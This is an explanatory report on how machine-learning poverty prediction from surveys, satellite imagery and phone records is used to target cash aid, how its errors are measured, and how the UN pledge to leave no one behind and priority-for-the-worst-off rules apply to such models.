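# Fairness in machine learning for poverty and development policy, and the UN pledge to leave no one behind

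## How predictions are used to decide who gets aid

Governments and aid agencies in many low- and middle-income countries use statistical models to estimate who is poor, then use the estimates to decide who receives cash, food or subsidised services. Choosing recipients is usually called targeting. The models range from a short formula that scores a household on its housing and possessions to machine-learning systems that predict poverty from satellite images or mobile phone records. Researchers who study the fairness of these models examine whom they miss, and whether they miss some groups more often than others.

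In 2015, UN member states adopted the 2030 Agenda, which has 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the first of which is to end poverty. They also pledged to leave no one behind and to try to reach the people furthest behind first. Prediction models could help because they give estimates even for villages that no survey team has visited. But Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) warned in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* that maps with systematic errors might in practice conflict with the Leave No One Behind principle. A model can be accurate on average and still miss the people furthest behind. Policymakers need to know how often that happens, who is missed, and what the pledge obliges anyone to do about it.

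### Why poverty is hard to observe

Most wealthy countries decide eligibility for benefits from recent data on household income. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* that governments of low- and lower-middle-income countries lack such data for most of their people, because much work there is informal and many families live partly on what they grow. Pritadrajati (2026) notes in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* that a salaried worker leaves records of wages, taxes and insurance contributions, while someone who sells cooked food from home or works on a farm only at harvest may leave almost none.

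Censuses do not fill the gap. In 2022 only half of the poorest countries had completed one in the previous ten years. The Democratic Republic of the Congo held its last census in 1984, when it had about 30 million people; by 2021 it had about 96 million. Nigeria's last census dates from 2006 and Togo's from 2010/11, according to the World Bank review *Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data Is Scarce* (Okamura, Ohlenburg and Tesliuc, 2024). Togo's census also did not ask about household wealth or poverty.

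Sample surveys use much better questions but cover very few people. Togo's 2018–19 national survey interviewed 6,172 households in a country of roughly 8 million people. Surveys are also expensive. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a yearly Demographic and Health Survey, one of the standard household surveys in poorer countries, at US$1.5 to 2 million per country. So a ministry may know roughly how many people are poor, and in which regions, without knowing which households are poor.

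This lack of data limited how many people received aid during the COVID-19 pandemic. Okamura and colleagues report that countries that could draw on existing databases reached 51% of their population on average with emergency payments, compared with 16% for countries that could not.

### Two ways to measure who is poor

Before anyone can predict poverty, someone has to measure it for at least a few thousand households. Two measures dominate.

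A household is in **consumption poverty** when the value of what it consumes, per person per day, falls below a poverty line. To measure this in Togo, interviewers spent about three hours with each household and asked about more than 200 food and non-food items. Statisticians then adjusted the total for local prices and divided it by household size, counted in adult equivalents. The World Bank has revised its international poverty line several times as price data changed, from $1 a day in 1990 to $2.15 in 2022.

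An **asset index** is a quicker substitute. Interviewers record whether the household has a radio, a motorcycle, a toilet, a solid floor, electricity and so on, and a formula turns the answers into one score:

*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ*

Each *a* is 1 if the household has the item and 0 if not, though analysts usually standardise these values first. The weights *w* normally come from principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make scores differ as much as possible between households. The method uses no direct measure of wealth. It relies instead on the tendency of households that have some of the items to have others too. The resulting score has no unit and no poverty line, and only ranks households relative to one another.

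Indices of this kind came into use in the late 1990s and soon became a standard part of international health surveys, according to *Analyses of inequalities in RMNCH*, a paper on maternal and child health. They depend a good deal on which items they include. Aiken and colleagues built one index for Togo from 24 assets and another, for a telephone survey, from 10. Owning a toilet, a radio and a motorcycle mostly determined scores on the second. It is also uncertain how well asset scores agree with consumption. *Issues in the construction of wealth indices* (Howe, Hargreaves and Huttly, 2008) raised this doubt with data from Malawi.

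Whichever figure a programme picks becomes its reference measure: analysts train the model on it and later judge the model against it.

### From a survey to a list of recipients

The models differ in their inputs, but the procedure is much the same in all of them.

1. A survey supplies the reference measure for a sample of households or places.
2. Analysts match each of these to cheaper data that also exist for everyone else, and fit a model that predicts the reference measure from the cheaper data.
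3. They run the model on the whole population, or as much of it as the cheaper data cover, and rank people or places from poorest to richest by predicted value.
4. The budget sets the cut-off. Those below it are eligible.

Let *yᵢ* be the surveyed consumption of household *i* and *xᵢ* the cheap data about it. In a common version of step 2, analysts choose a function *f* that minimises the sum of squared errors, *Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²*. They set aside part of the sample to check the predictions on households that were not used to choose *f*. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, for example, trained on three quarters of the regions in each country and tested on the remaining quarter. In step 4, a budget of *B* covers *K = B/b* recipients at *b* each, and the programme pays the *K* with the lowest predicted consumption.

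An error of a given size adds the same amount to the sum in step 2 whether the household is destitute or comfortable. The fitting procedure therefore will not necessarily be accurate for the poorest households unless someone designs it to be.

Some programmes set the cut-off by how many people their budget can cover. The rural expansion of Novissi, an emergency cash programme that Togo's government launched in April 2020, had money for 29% of the people in the areas it covered. In a simulation of that programme, Aiken and colleagues assumed a budget of US$4 million and a population of 154,238, enough to give about $26 to each person or about $89 to each of the poorest 29%. Other programmes use a fixed line. From 2021, the charity GiveDirectly ran a pilot in the Khongoni area of rural Malawi that admitted everyone whose predicted consumption was below $1.90 a day. About 80% of the local population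 lived below that line.

### Three kinds of model

#### Proxy means tests

A proxy means test ranks households by their estimated consumption. The estimate is based on traits that an interviewer can quickly see or ask about, such as the material of the walls and roof, the adults' schooling, the number of people in the household, and their possessions. The model is traditionally an ordinary linear regression, so the test is a scorecard with a fixed number of points for each answer. The poverty probability index is a similar, shorter scorecard with ten questions.

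The estimates are rough. The test that Aiken and colleagues used for rural Togo accounted for about 48% of the variation in consumption between households. Accuracy also declines as the survey behind the formula ages. The larger practical drawback is that someone has to survey every candidate household, so the cost grows with the number screened.

#### Satellite poverty maps

A poverty map ranks places by how poor they are. The older technique combines a census with a household survey, so it is no use where the last census is decades old. The newer one uses differences in roofs, roads, fields and night-time lights between richer and poorer areas. In *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) applied such a model to Nigeria. The survey used to build it had reached only 14% of the wards, the smallest administrative units,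 and the model estimated poverty in the rest.

Okamura and colleagues describe the map for Togo step by step. Researchers divided the country into squares 2.4 km wide and computed average consumption in the squares where the national survey had interviewed someone. They linked these averages to 112 features from satellite images, mobile network equipment, road density, rainfall and the like, trained a model on the pairs, and predicted consumption for every square in the country. They then averaged the squares within each canton, a small administrative district, with more weight on the populous ones, and ranked all 397 cantons. (The researchers' own 2022 article describes the map as one of relative wealth, not of consumption. The two accounts agree on the squares and the weighting.)

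If a programme uses only a map to choose recipients, everyone in a selected place is eligible, rich or poor, and nobody outside it is. Programmes therefore often add a second filter for individuals. Errors in the maps themselves, especially between town and countryside, are a separate issue.

#### Phone-data models

A phone-data model ranks individual mobile subscribers, not households. It uses records that network operators already keep of how often a subscriber makes calls, when and from which towers, and how much airtime they buy. It does not use the content of calls. In Togo, researchers surveyed a sample of subscribers, matched the answers to phone records from the country's two operators, and trained a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use. The correlation between predicted and surveyed values was between 0.41 and 0.46, which is high enough to be useful but leaves large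 errors for individuals.

For the rural programme, interviewers could not measure consumption over the telephone, so the researchers trained the phone model on a proxy means test score, which is itself a model's estimate. GiveDirectly did the same in Khongoni. An error in the proxy means test can pass into the phone model, and evaluating the phone model against proxy means test scores will not reveal it.

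Phone models also become less accurate over time. Aiken and colleagues found that precision (the share of those selected who are truly poor) was 10–14% lower when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old. That loss is nearly as large as the model's advantage over picking poor areas.

Phone-based models are fast and inexpensive to use. Once a model exists, scoring another million subscribers costs very little, according to *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network on anti-poverty programmes. The most direct comparison with the older method, the proxy means test, comes from Bangladesh. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) had to select the 22,000 poorest of 106,000 listed households for transfers of $300, and surveyed the consumption of 5,000 households to check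 the methods. The proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households and the phone model 32%, according to Pritadrajati. A lottery would have found about 21%. The phone model was still more cost-effective for national programmes, which screen very large numbers of households, because it leaves more of the budget for the payments.

### Where programmes use them

From November 2020, Togo's Novissi cash-transfer program used a satellite map to choose the poorest cantons and a model based on phone data to choose the poorest mobile subscribers within them. It paid about 139,000 people.

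The Democratic Republic of the Congo did not train a poverty model for its cash transfer programme in the capital, Kinshasa. Mukherjee, Bermeo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Digital-First Approach to Emergency Cash Transfers* that officials used satellite images, among other data, to score small areas on four indicators (precarious construction, building density, flood risk and poor access to jobs), and added up the scores. They then invited phone subscribers to apply if they had no smartphone, were on a prepaid plan, spent less than $5 a month and made no international calls. Applicants got the money on a first-come, first-served basis.

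In Khongoni, Malawi, a phone-data model selected 3,052 of a pilot's 12,800 recipients. In the government's much larger urban programme, for more than 199,000 households, officials picked the neighbourhoods from city records and earlier reports, and two UN agencies later used satellite images to check the choice in two of the four cities (Paul, Msowoya and colleagues, 2021, *Malawi COVID-19 Urban Cash Intervention Process Evaluation Report*). The research literature has nevertheless listed this programme among the uses of satellite poverty maps.

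Accounts conflict on whether Nigeria used poverty maps to target emergency transfers. J-PAL reports that the maps were used to direct transfers to one million people. Okamura and colleagues write that the government never used its map to choose areas because it feared an appearance of favouritism. Instead, they write, it sent mass text messages far beyond the priority areas. Their account is probably more reliable for the emergency programme, because it is more detailed and gives a reason for the government's decision.

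At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), though the count comes from a 2018 source. Many of these tests draw on social registries, which are databases of households that might qualify for some programme. Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi (2025), in *Global Insights on Social Registries*, found registries in 62 of the 131 countries they surveyed, with records on more than 1.1 billion people. This doesn't show how many countries use models, since a registry can also serve programmes that select by age or disability. Many registries rely on occasional mass surveys and are out of date. According to the World Bank's *Social Registries as Digital Platforms for Inclusive Service Delivery* (2025), 29 of the 62 countries are extending their registries to areas such as health, education and job programmes. A household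 could then lose more than one benefit because of a single registry error.

Phone and satellite data have been used to select far fewer people. J-PAL counts a little over 300,000 households and individuals in programmes that drew on the Togo research, though some of these programmes used digital tools without a trained model. New pilots continue, and one in the Malawian city of Mzuzu in 2025 cut delivery time from nine months to three and a half. Researchers have published fine-grained wealth maps for all 135 low- and middle-income countries, but the documented use of these maps is much less widespread.

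### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a village has ten households, the poverty line is $2.00 per person per day, and the budget covers three households.

| Household | True consumption | Predicted consumption | Truly poor | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.90 | $2.50 | yes | no |
| B | $1.20 | $1.70 | yes | yes |
| C | $1.60 | $1.90 | yes | yes |
| D | $2.10 | $1.80 | no | yes |
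| E | $2.40 | $2.60 | no | no |
| F | $2.80 | $2.70 | no | no |
| G | $3.30 | $3.10 | no | no |
| H | $3.90 | $3.40 | no | no |
| I | $4.80 | $4.00 | no | no |
| J | $6.50 | $5.80 | no | no |

The programme pays the three households with the lowest predictions: B, D and C.

- Household A is an **exclusion error**: it is poor and gets nothing. The exclusion error rate is one in three, because the programme misses one of the three poor households.
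- Household D is an **inclusion error**: it gets the money although it is not poor. One of the three selected households is in this position, so the inclusion error rate is also one in three. (Some authors divide by the number of non-poor households instead, which would give one in seven.)
- **Recall** is the share of the poor whom the programme selects, here two thirds. It equals 1 minus the exclusion error rate.
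- **Precision** is the share of the selected who are poor, here also two thirds. It equals 1 minus the inclusion error rate.

If *P* households are poor, *S* are selected and *T* are both, recall is *T/P* and precision is *T/S*. The two are equal when the programme selects exactly as many households as are poor (*S = P*). Each poor household that the programme misses then leaves a place that goes to a non-poor household. The Togo study and the satellite study both set up their tests this way, so they report a single figure for both measures.

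With a different budget, recall and precision are no longer equal. If there is money for only two households, B and D get it, recall falls to one third, and precision falls to one half. With money for four, A also gets aid, recall rises to 100%, and precision is three quarters.

Inclusion and exclusion error rates often differ when a programme applies a fixed line to the predictions. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites average inclusion errors of about 37% and exclusion errors of about 72% for a basic proxy means test across nine African countries. Taken at face value, these averages imply that the test selected fewer than half as many households as were poor. Predictions tend to lie closer to the average than the true values do, so fewer households are predicted to fall below the line than actually do.

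A recall figure also means little without the share of the population that the programme selects, because a lottery that picks 30% of households will find about 30% of the poor. Novissi's phone model clearly beat that, with a recall of 47% for the poorest 29%. In Khongoni, the target was the poorest 80% of the population, and the model's recall was 83%, only three percentage points more than a lottery would have achieved. When analysts tested the same model on the poorest 30%, recall was 42%.

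Recall and precision don't show which poor households a programme misses. In the invented village, the programme misses A, the poorest household, even though the average prediction is exactly right, at $2.95, and the model classifies eight households out of ten correctly. If the predictions for A and C were swapped, the programme would pay A and miss C, whose consumption is nearly twice as high, but recall and precision would not change. For a government that has promised to reach the furthest behind first, that outcome would be better.

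One remedy is to narrow the target group and test again. When the target was the poorest tenth of the population in Khongoni, the phone model classified 84% of people correctly, compared with 90% for a rule that selected nobody. It identified only 20% of the target group, though that is twice the share a lottery would find.

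## What the Leave No One Behind pledge says and how it is read

The pledge is in paragraph 4 of *Transforming our world* (2015), the UN General Assembly resolution that contains the 2030 Agenda. In it, heads of state and government "pledge that no one will be left behind". They "wish to see" the 17 goals "met for all nations and peoples and for all segments of society", and say they "will endeavour to reach the furthest behind first".

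The paragraph commits governments to meeting the goals for everyone and to trying to reach the worst-off people first. A government can keep one commitment without the other. For example, Target 1.1 is to end extreme poverty for all people by 2030. A government that left the very poorest until 2029 could still meet this target, but it would not have reached the furthest behind first.

Reaching the people furthest behind first can be expensive. In *Leaving no one behind*, a background paper for the UN's Committee for Development Policy, Klasen and Fleurbaey (2018) ask whether a government should concentrate infrastructure in lagging regions if doing so slows national growth. They prioritize the long-term well-being of those left behind, but think that helping people move to busier regions may sometimes serve it better than supporting them where they live. Giving priority to the poorest does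 not always cost more. *What does it mean to leave no one behind?*, a 2018 discussion paper from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), cites a UNICEF finding that $1 million spent on the health of the poorest children prevented nearly twice as many deaths as the same sum spent on children who were not poor.

The resolution lists people with particular needs, including children, people with disabilities, people living with HIV, older people, indigenous peoples, refugees and migrants. It also lists kinds of country that deserve special attention, such as the least developed and the landlocked. It does not rank any of these or define "furthest behind".

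### A political commitment, not a treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 25 September 2015. It is not a treaty and sets up no court or penalty. Governments described the targets as "aspirational and global" and left each country to set its own national targets. They report on progress in Voluntary National Reviews, which they present to the High-level Political Forum, a yearly UN meeting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN negotiations, describes the whole Agenda as a voluntary commitment in *Highlights and images for 15 July 2026* (2026).

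Some of what the pledge covers is nevertheless binding under human rights treaties. In the resolution, states agreed to carry out the Agenda in line with their obligations under international law. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Leaving No One Behind* (2017) points out that all the core UN human rights treaties include equality and non-discrimination. For instance, a state that has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child may not discriminate between children by ethnicity or disability, whether or not it supports the Agenda.

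The promise about the furthest behind has weaker legal support. The Board cites minimum living standards below which human rights law allows no one to fall, and says that cutbacks should not hit the poorest disproportionately, but neither is a rule about whom to help first.

### The complaint about the earlier goals

The Agenda replaced the Millennium Development Goals, which ran until 2015. Critics said those goals focused attention on national averages. A country could report falling poverty or child mortality while an ethnic minority or a remote region made no progress. The Chief Executives Board accepts this criticism and adds that the averages hid rising inequality.

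Klasen and Fleurbaey think the complaint is "only partly true". One of the earlier goals was universal primary education, which a country could achieve only by getting every child into school. Others called for cutting child mortality by two thirds and maternal mortality by three quarters. Klasen and Fleurbaey argue that countries could not make such large reductions without big gains among the most deprived.

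Their argument is convincing for schooling, and plausible for mortality where most deaths occur among the poor. It is weaker for the target of halving income poverty. Where 40% of people are poor, a government can halve the rate by lifting the better-off half of the poor above the poverty line, without changing anything for the poorest fifth of the population. The problem remains in the current goals, because target 1.2 is again to halve poverty, as each country defines it.

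*‘Leaving no one behind’ as a site of contestation and reinterpretation* (Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad, 2018) traces the phrase to a 2012 report by the charity Save the Children, which proposed ten goals that countries would achieve for everyone. A UN panel co-chaired by David Cameron, then the British prime minister, included the idea in its 2013 proposals.

### Countries, groups or individuals

Applying the pledge requires deciding who or what can be behind. Klasen and Fleurbaey distinguish countries, groups within countries, and individuals. The choice affects where money goes. They cite research from 2012 that found that most of the world's extremely poor people lived in middle-income countries, so a donor that helped only the poorest countries would miss most of them. They recommend identifying the worst-off people regardless of borders, while accepting that national governments make most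 of the policies that affect them.

Governments have used the ambiguity to apply the pledge in different ways. Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad found ten national reviews from 2017 that used the phrase "the furthest behind" or something similar. Five came from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and applied the phrase to foreign aid. Belgium, for example, cited its decision to give at least half of its aid to the least developed countries and fragile states. The other five, from Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Guatemala and Thailand, referred to marginalised people at home.

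Being left behind can be measured in absolute or relative terms. In absolute terms, a person is behind if they fall below a fixed standard that applies everywhere, such as a poverty line of $1.90 a day. In relative terms, they are behind if they have much less than others in their own society. Klasen and Fleurbaey favour the absolute measure for global monitoring but want countries, including rich ones, to look at relative deprivation too. They cite the economist Amartya Sen's point that being able to live without shame depends partly on what one's neighbours have.

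UNDP counts both absolute and relative disadvantage. It describes relative disadvantage as including ranking below the median in outcomes that the goals cover. Taken literally, that would put about half of any population behind on each outcome, so identifying the furthest behind requires a further test. By contrast, a model trained on an asset index, which has no poverty line, can identify the poorest tenth of a country but cannot show whether they are destitute.

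### Vertical and horizontal inequality

**Vertical inequality** is inequality between richer and poorer individuals or households. **Horizontal inequality** is inequality between social groups, such as ethnic groups, or women and men. UN agencies are concerned about both, but Klasen and Fleurbaey note that the agencies worry particularly about gaps between groups, which often result from discrimination and can lead to conflict. The Chief Executives Board treats a persistent gap between groups as a warning sign of discrimination, but not as proof.

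A policy can reduce one kind of inequality and increase the other. In an invented example, a district has five majority and five minority households of equal size, and a programme raises consumption only among the minority households.

| | Majority | Minority before | Minority after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person per day | $2.20, $2.50, $3.00, $3.40, $3.90 | $0.80, $1.50, $1.90, $2.30, $2.50 | $0.80, $2.40, $3.20, $4.00, $4.60 |
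| Group average | $3.00 | $1.80 | $3.00 |
| Households below $2.00 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The gap between the group averages disappears, but the poorest household still lives on $0.80. Statisticians can separate the two kinds of inequality. With variance as the measure and groups of equal size, the formula is:

*total variance = variance between the group averages + average variance within the groups*

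Before the programme, total inequality in the district is 0.73, of which 0.36 is between the groups and 0.37 within them. Afterwards, inequality between the groups is zero, but inequality within them has risen to 1.07, so the total is higher than before.

Klasen and Fleurbaey point out this problem in the UN's monitoring, which relies heavily on group averages. An average can hide people left behind within a group because it combines them with people who are doing well. They propose reporting the percentage of people in each group who have reached a target. In the example, that percentage would show that one minority household is still poor, but not how poor, because a household at $0.80 counts the same as one at $1.99. A government that wants to reach the furthest behind first also needs to know how far below the poverty line people are.

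### The duty to break statistics down

Governments agreed in the resolution that reviews of the goals should use data disaggregated (broken down) by income, sex, age, race, ethnicity, migration status, disability, location and other characteristics that matter nationally. The UN Statistical Commission, which oversees the indicators, repeated the list but added "where relevant". Since the reviews are voluntary, the resolution alone does little to stop a government from leaving out an awkward category.

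The Chief Executives Board argues for a stricter duty. It reasons that states already have a legal obligation not to discriminate, and that they cannot tell whether they are meeting it without data on the groups concerned. It therefore wants countries to move towards collecting data on every legally prohibited ground of discrimination, including language, religion and sexual orientation. The Board acknowledges that some grounds are hard to turn into survey questions, and that collecting such data carries risks that require safeguards.

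National reviews covered these groups unevenly. Of the 43 that Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad read, 39 named women or gender among those at risk of being left behind and 37 named people with disabilities. Only 18 named race, ethnicity or religion, and 11 named indigenous peoples. India's review mentioned caste once, in a sentence about using the Socio Economic Caste Census to identify beneficiaries of development programmes.

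In paragraph 76 of the resolution, governments also promised to promote public-private cooperation in the use of new sources of data, such as earth observation, provided that countries keep ownership of the monitoring. A satellite poverty map can break poverty down in great detail by location, but not by most of the other categories on the list. Togo's map, which gives a single estimate per square, does not show whether women or people with disabilities in a square are poorer than their neighbours.

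### How UN agencies interpret the pledge

The Chief Executives Board endorsed a common framework in November 2016. It has three components:

- **Equality** means moving towards equal opportunities and outcomes for all groups. The Board does not call for everyone to have the same income, but it does want groups to become more equal in outcomes such as literacy.
- **Non-discrimination** is the prohibition on treating people worse on grounds that human rights treaties identify, such as sex, race or disability.
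- **Equity** is fairness in how a society distributes costs, benefits and opportunities. It is the broadest of the three ideas and has the least legal precision.

The Board insists that equality does not mean identical treatment. Under the UN's disability convention, failing to make reasonable adjustments for a person's needs is discrimination. A proxy means test gives every household the same points for the same answers, but this does not make it fair in the Board's sense if the same possessions mean different things for people with different needs.

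UNDP concentrates on causes. Its discussion paper lists five factors that explain why people fall behind:

- **Discrimination:** unfair treatment because of identity. In Viet Nam, a child from the Kinh majority is three and a half times less likely to die before the age of five than a child from another ethnic group.
- **Geography:** isolation, environmental hazards or poor services where a person lives. In Tunisia, being born in a town or in the countryside explained close to half of the disparities in access to sanitation.
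- **Governance:** unjust or ineffective institutions, and exclusion from decisions.
- **Socio-economic status:** low income, poor health, little schooling, or few chances to earn and save.
- **Shocks and fragility:** exposure to conflict, disasters, epidemics or economic crises.

UNDP expects the furthest behind to face several of these factors at once, and advises governments against relying on any single measure. A poverty model estimates only part of one factor, socio-economic status. It may use location as an input, but an official cannot tell from a low consumption estimate whether the cause is a drought or a discriminatory land law. UNDP also observes that marginalised communities, who have the least say in decisions, are the least likely to appear in the data that governments use to allocate resources. The people who most need to be identified may therefore be scarce in the survey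 used to train the model.

### The criticism that the pledge sidelines inequality

Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad argue that governments have settled for a much narrower reading of the pledge. Of the 43 reviews from 2017, 39 mentioned the pledge but only 16 set out a strategy linked to it. They conclude that most countries treat it as help for the very poor, delivered through social protection such as cash benefits. They also cite a Committee for Development Policy analysis, which found that 34 of the 39 reviews discussed social protection and only five explicitly mentioned macroeconomic measures.

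These counts only partly support the conclusion. A government can discuss social protection without reducing the pledge to it, and Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad themselves count 28 reviews as addressing economic disparity. The reviews are also governments' descriptions of their own policies, written less than two years after the goals took effect. Still, some governments linked the pledge directly to targeting the poor. In a section on targeting the poor and leaving no one behind, Nigeria's review presented a national register of poor households as a signature initiative. India said its use of census data to select beneficiaries was in line with the pledge. On this reading, a government could claim to be keeping its promise simply by building a better targeting system.

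Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad also make a more political argument. During the negotiations, most developing countries wanted a separate goal on inequality and most developed countries opposed it. The goal survived as Goal 10, but without a target for the distribution of income and wealth. Its main economic target is for the incomes of the poorest 40% to grow faster than the national average. Many campaigners, and several governments, had wanted an indicator that covered the rich as well, most often the Palma ratio:

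*Palma ratio = income share of the richest 10% ÷ income share of the poorest 40%*

One measure can improve while the other worsens. Suppose the share of national income going to the poorest 40% rises from 15% to 15.5%, while that of the richest 10% rises from 40% to 45%. The country has met the target, since the incomes of the poorest 40% have grown faster than average. But the Palma ratio has risen from 2.7 to 2.9, because the share of the richest 10% grew even more, while that of the middle 50% fell.

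Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad argue that the language of leaving no one behind helped keep extreme inequality off the agenda by presenting inequality as a problem of including the poor. They say it can even be seen as "a coup against equality", but they also think advocates of equality can use it to press for reforms. The Chief Executives Board has used it that way. In its framework, the Board includes progressive taxation and action against tax evasion, and says that concern about inequality should extend to those at the top.

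Both readings are possible because the wording is loose, and there is a case for keeping it that way. Klasen and Fleurbaey suggest that "constructive ambiguity" may have secured broad support, and Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad agree that the phrase may have won consensus only because it was vague. A text that defined the furthest behind or limited the share of the rich would probably not have passed without a vote. But Klasen and Fleurbaey also say that the UN will eventually have to define the pledge clearly. They would use the pledge to judge a country's whole development strategy and reserve targeted programmes for people the strategy fails to reach.

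### The pledge in 2026

Most of the goals are off course for 2030. Of the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly and 15% are worse than in 2015, according to the United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push*. The United Nations also reports that one in ten people still live in extreme poverty. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a UN research network, projects that countries will meet only 16% of the targets by 2030, according to WAME's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026).

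A decade ago the UN had figures for only half of its indicators, and now it has them for nearly all. But an indicator may have a national figure with no breakdown by ethnicity or disability, so the UN may still be unable to tell who is being left behind.

Political support is no longer unanimous. In March 2025 a US representative told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the Agenda and its goals, according to the United Nations' record of that day's meetings, *Education for Democracy, Agreement on Conservation of Marine Biological Diversity*. Iran's representative called the Agenda "absolutely non-legally binding", and Argentina's said every state was free to take part or not. That July, ministers at the High-level Political Forum voted 154 to 2 to adopt a declaration upholding the principle of leaving no one behind, with the United States and Israel against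 (United Nations, 2025). The forum adopted another declaration in July 2026, and several states dissociated themselves from particular paragraphs (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026*, 2026).

The US position makes it harder to present the pledge as one that every government accepts. It does not change the pledge's legal status, which was voluntary from the start, or any state's duties under human rights treaties. Formal UN talks on what should follow the Agenda are due to begin in 2027, according to SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026). Governments will then have a chance to keep, tighten or drop the pledge's wording.

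### What to check in a model

Although the pledge is vague, an analyst can derive three separate tests from it for a model that helps to decide who gets aid.

- **Everyone is counted.** The analyst checks what share of the population the survey, the input data and the final ranking cover, and who is outside them. A person without a phone gets no score from a phone-data model. If the analyst tests the model only on subscribers, that person will not even appear as an exclusion error.
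- **No group is at a disadvantage.** The analyst compares exclusion error rates between women and men, ethnic groups, or town and countryside. This requires data on which group each household belongs to.
- **The worst off come first.** The analyst checks how many of the very poorest the model finds, and whether it ranks them ahead of people who are poor but better off.

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. A lottery among all residents, for example, would count everyone and, on average, miss the same share of the poor in every group, but it would not give priority to the worst off.

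Even a perfect model cannot always pass all three. Suppose it correctly identifies 100 poor households, but the budget covers only 50. Fifty of the households belong to one ethnic group and live on about $1.00 per person per day, and the other fifty belong to another group and live on about $1.80. If the programme pays the poorest households first, every payment goes to the first group, so the exclusion error rate is 0% in that group and 100% in the other. To equalise the rates, the programme would have to pay 25 households living on $1.80 and turn away 25 living on $1.00.

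## Priority for the worst off as a rule for ranking people

A programme that is meant to reach the furthest behind first has to decide how much priority to give them. It may have to choose between helping a destitute household a little and helping a less poor household a lot, and the pledge gives no guidance on this choice. Economists and philosophers have proposed several precise rules, and a programme can use any of them to rank recipients or evaluate a model.

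### Headcount, gap and squared gap

The most common poverty measures belong to a family that the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published in 1984:

*Pα = (1/n) × Σ [(z − yᵢ)/z]ᵅ*

Here *n* is the number of households, *z* is the poverty line and *yᵢ* is the consumption of household *i*. The sum covers only the households below the line. The exponent α determines how much the depth of poverty matters:

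- With α = 0, the formula gives the **poverty headcount**, the share of households that are poor. Each poor household counts as 1, however poor it is.
- With α = 1, it gives the **poverty gap**, the average shortfall from the line as a fraction of the line. Households above the line count as having no shortfall.
- With α = 2, it gives the **squared gap**. A shortfall twice as large counts four times as much.

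Suppose the poverty line is 100, three households are at 95, 60 and 20, and a programme has 10 units to give to one of them. The table shows how much each measure would fall. It leaves out *n* and the division by *z*, which are the same whoever gets the money.

| Who gets the 10 units | Fall in number of poor | Fall in total gap | Fall in total squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household at 95 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
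| Household at 60 | 0 | 10 | 700 |
| Household at 20 | 0 | 10 | 1,500 |

An official who wants to cut the headcount would give the 10 units to the first household, the only one they can lift over the poverty line. The poverty gap falls by the same amount whether the second or the third household gets the money. The squared gap falls most if the third household gets it, because that reduces it by 1,500 (80² − 70²), compared with 700 (40² − 30²) for the second.

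Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, point out that as α approaches infinity, only the poorest person's poverty gap matters. The headcount, where α is zero, gives a government a reason to start with the people just under the poverty line, as does the UN target of halving poverty.

### Graduated and absolute priority

These measures ignore whatever happens above the poverty line. A more general approach, which philosophers call prioritarianism, covers everyone. As Adler and Norheim explain in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, a prioritarian adds up people's well-being after putting each person's level through a function *g*:

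*W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)*

Under **graduated priority**, the function always rises, but more and more slowly, so the same gain adds more to *W* when it goes to someone worse off. A utilitarian adds up the levels as they are, which gives the worse off no priority. The squared gap is a form of graduated priority that doesn't count gains above the poverty line.

A common choice for *g*, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, treats consumption as well-being:

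*g(y) = y¹⁻ᵖ / (1 − ρ)*, or *log y* when ρ = 1 (the exponent is 1 − ρ)

The parameter ρ measures aversion to inequality. A small payment to a household at *y* counts (*z/y*)ᵖ times as much as the same payment to a household at the poverty line, again with ρ as the exponent. With ρ = 1, the weights for the three households are about 1.05, 1.7 and 5. With ρ = 2, they are 1.1, 2.8 and 25. (Dietrich and colleagues print the fraction upside down, which would give poorer households less weight, but their text makes the intention clear.)

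Under **absolute priority**, any gain to the worst off outweighs any gain to people who are better off. The usual formal version, leximin, compares two outcomes by the level of the worst-off person in each. If those levels are equal, it compares the second worst off, and so on.

Graduated and absolute priority produce the same ranking as long as a payment benefits every household equally. In the example, both put the household at 20 first. They can conflict only when the poorest gain less. Suppose the household at 20, the third in the example, lives so far from a road that delivery uses up 6 of the 10 units. Paying it now reduces the squared gap by 80² − 76² = 624, which is less than the 700 from paying the second household. Ranking by the squared gap would then put the second household first, while absolute priority would keep the third household first.

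A good measure of how strongly a rule favors the poorest household is how small that household's gain can get before the rule switches to another household. The next table shows how much the third household must receive to match 10 units for the second.

| Rule | Amount that must reach the household at 20 |
|---|---|
| Poverty gap | 10 |
| Squared gap | 4.5 |
| Atkinson function, ρ = 1 | 3.3 |
| Atkinson function, ρ = 2 | 1 |
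| Absolute priority | any amount above zero |

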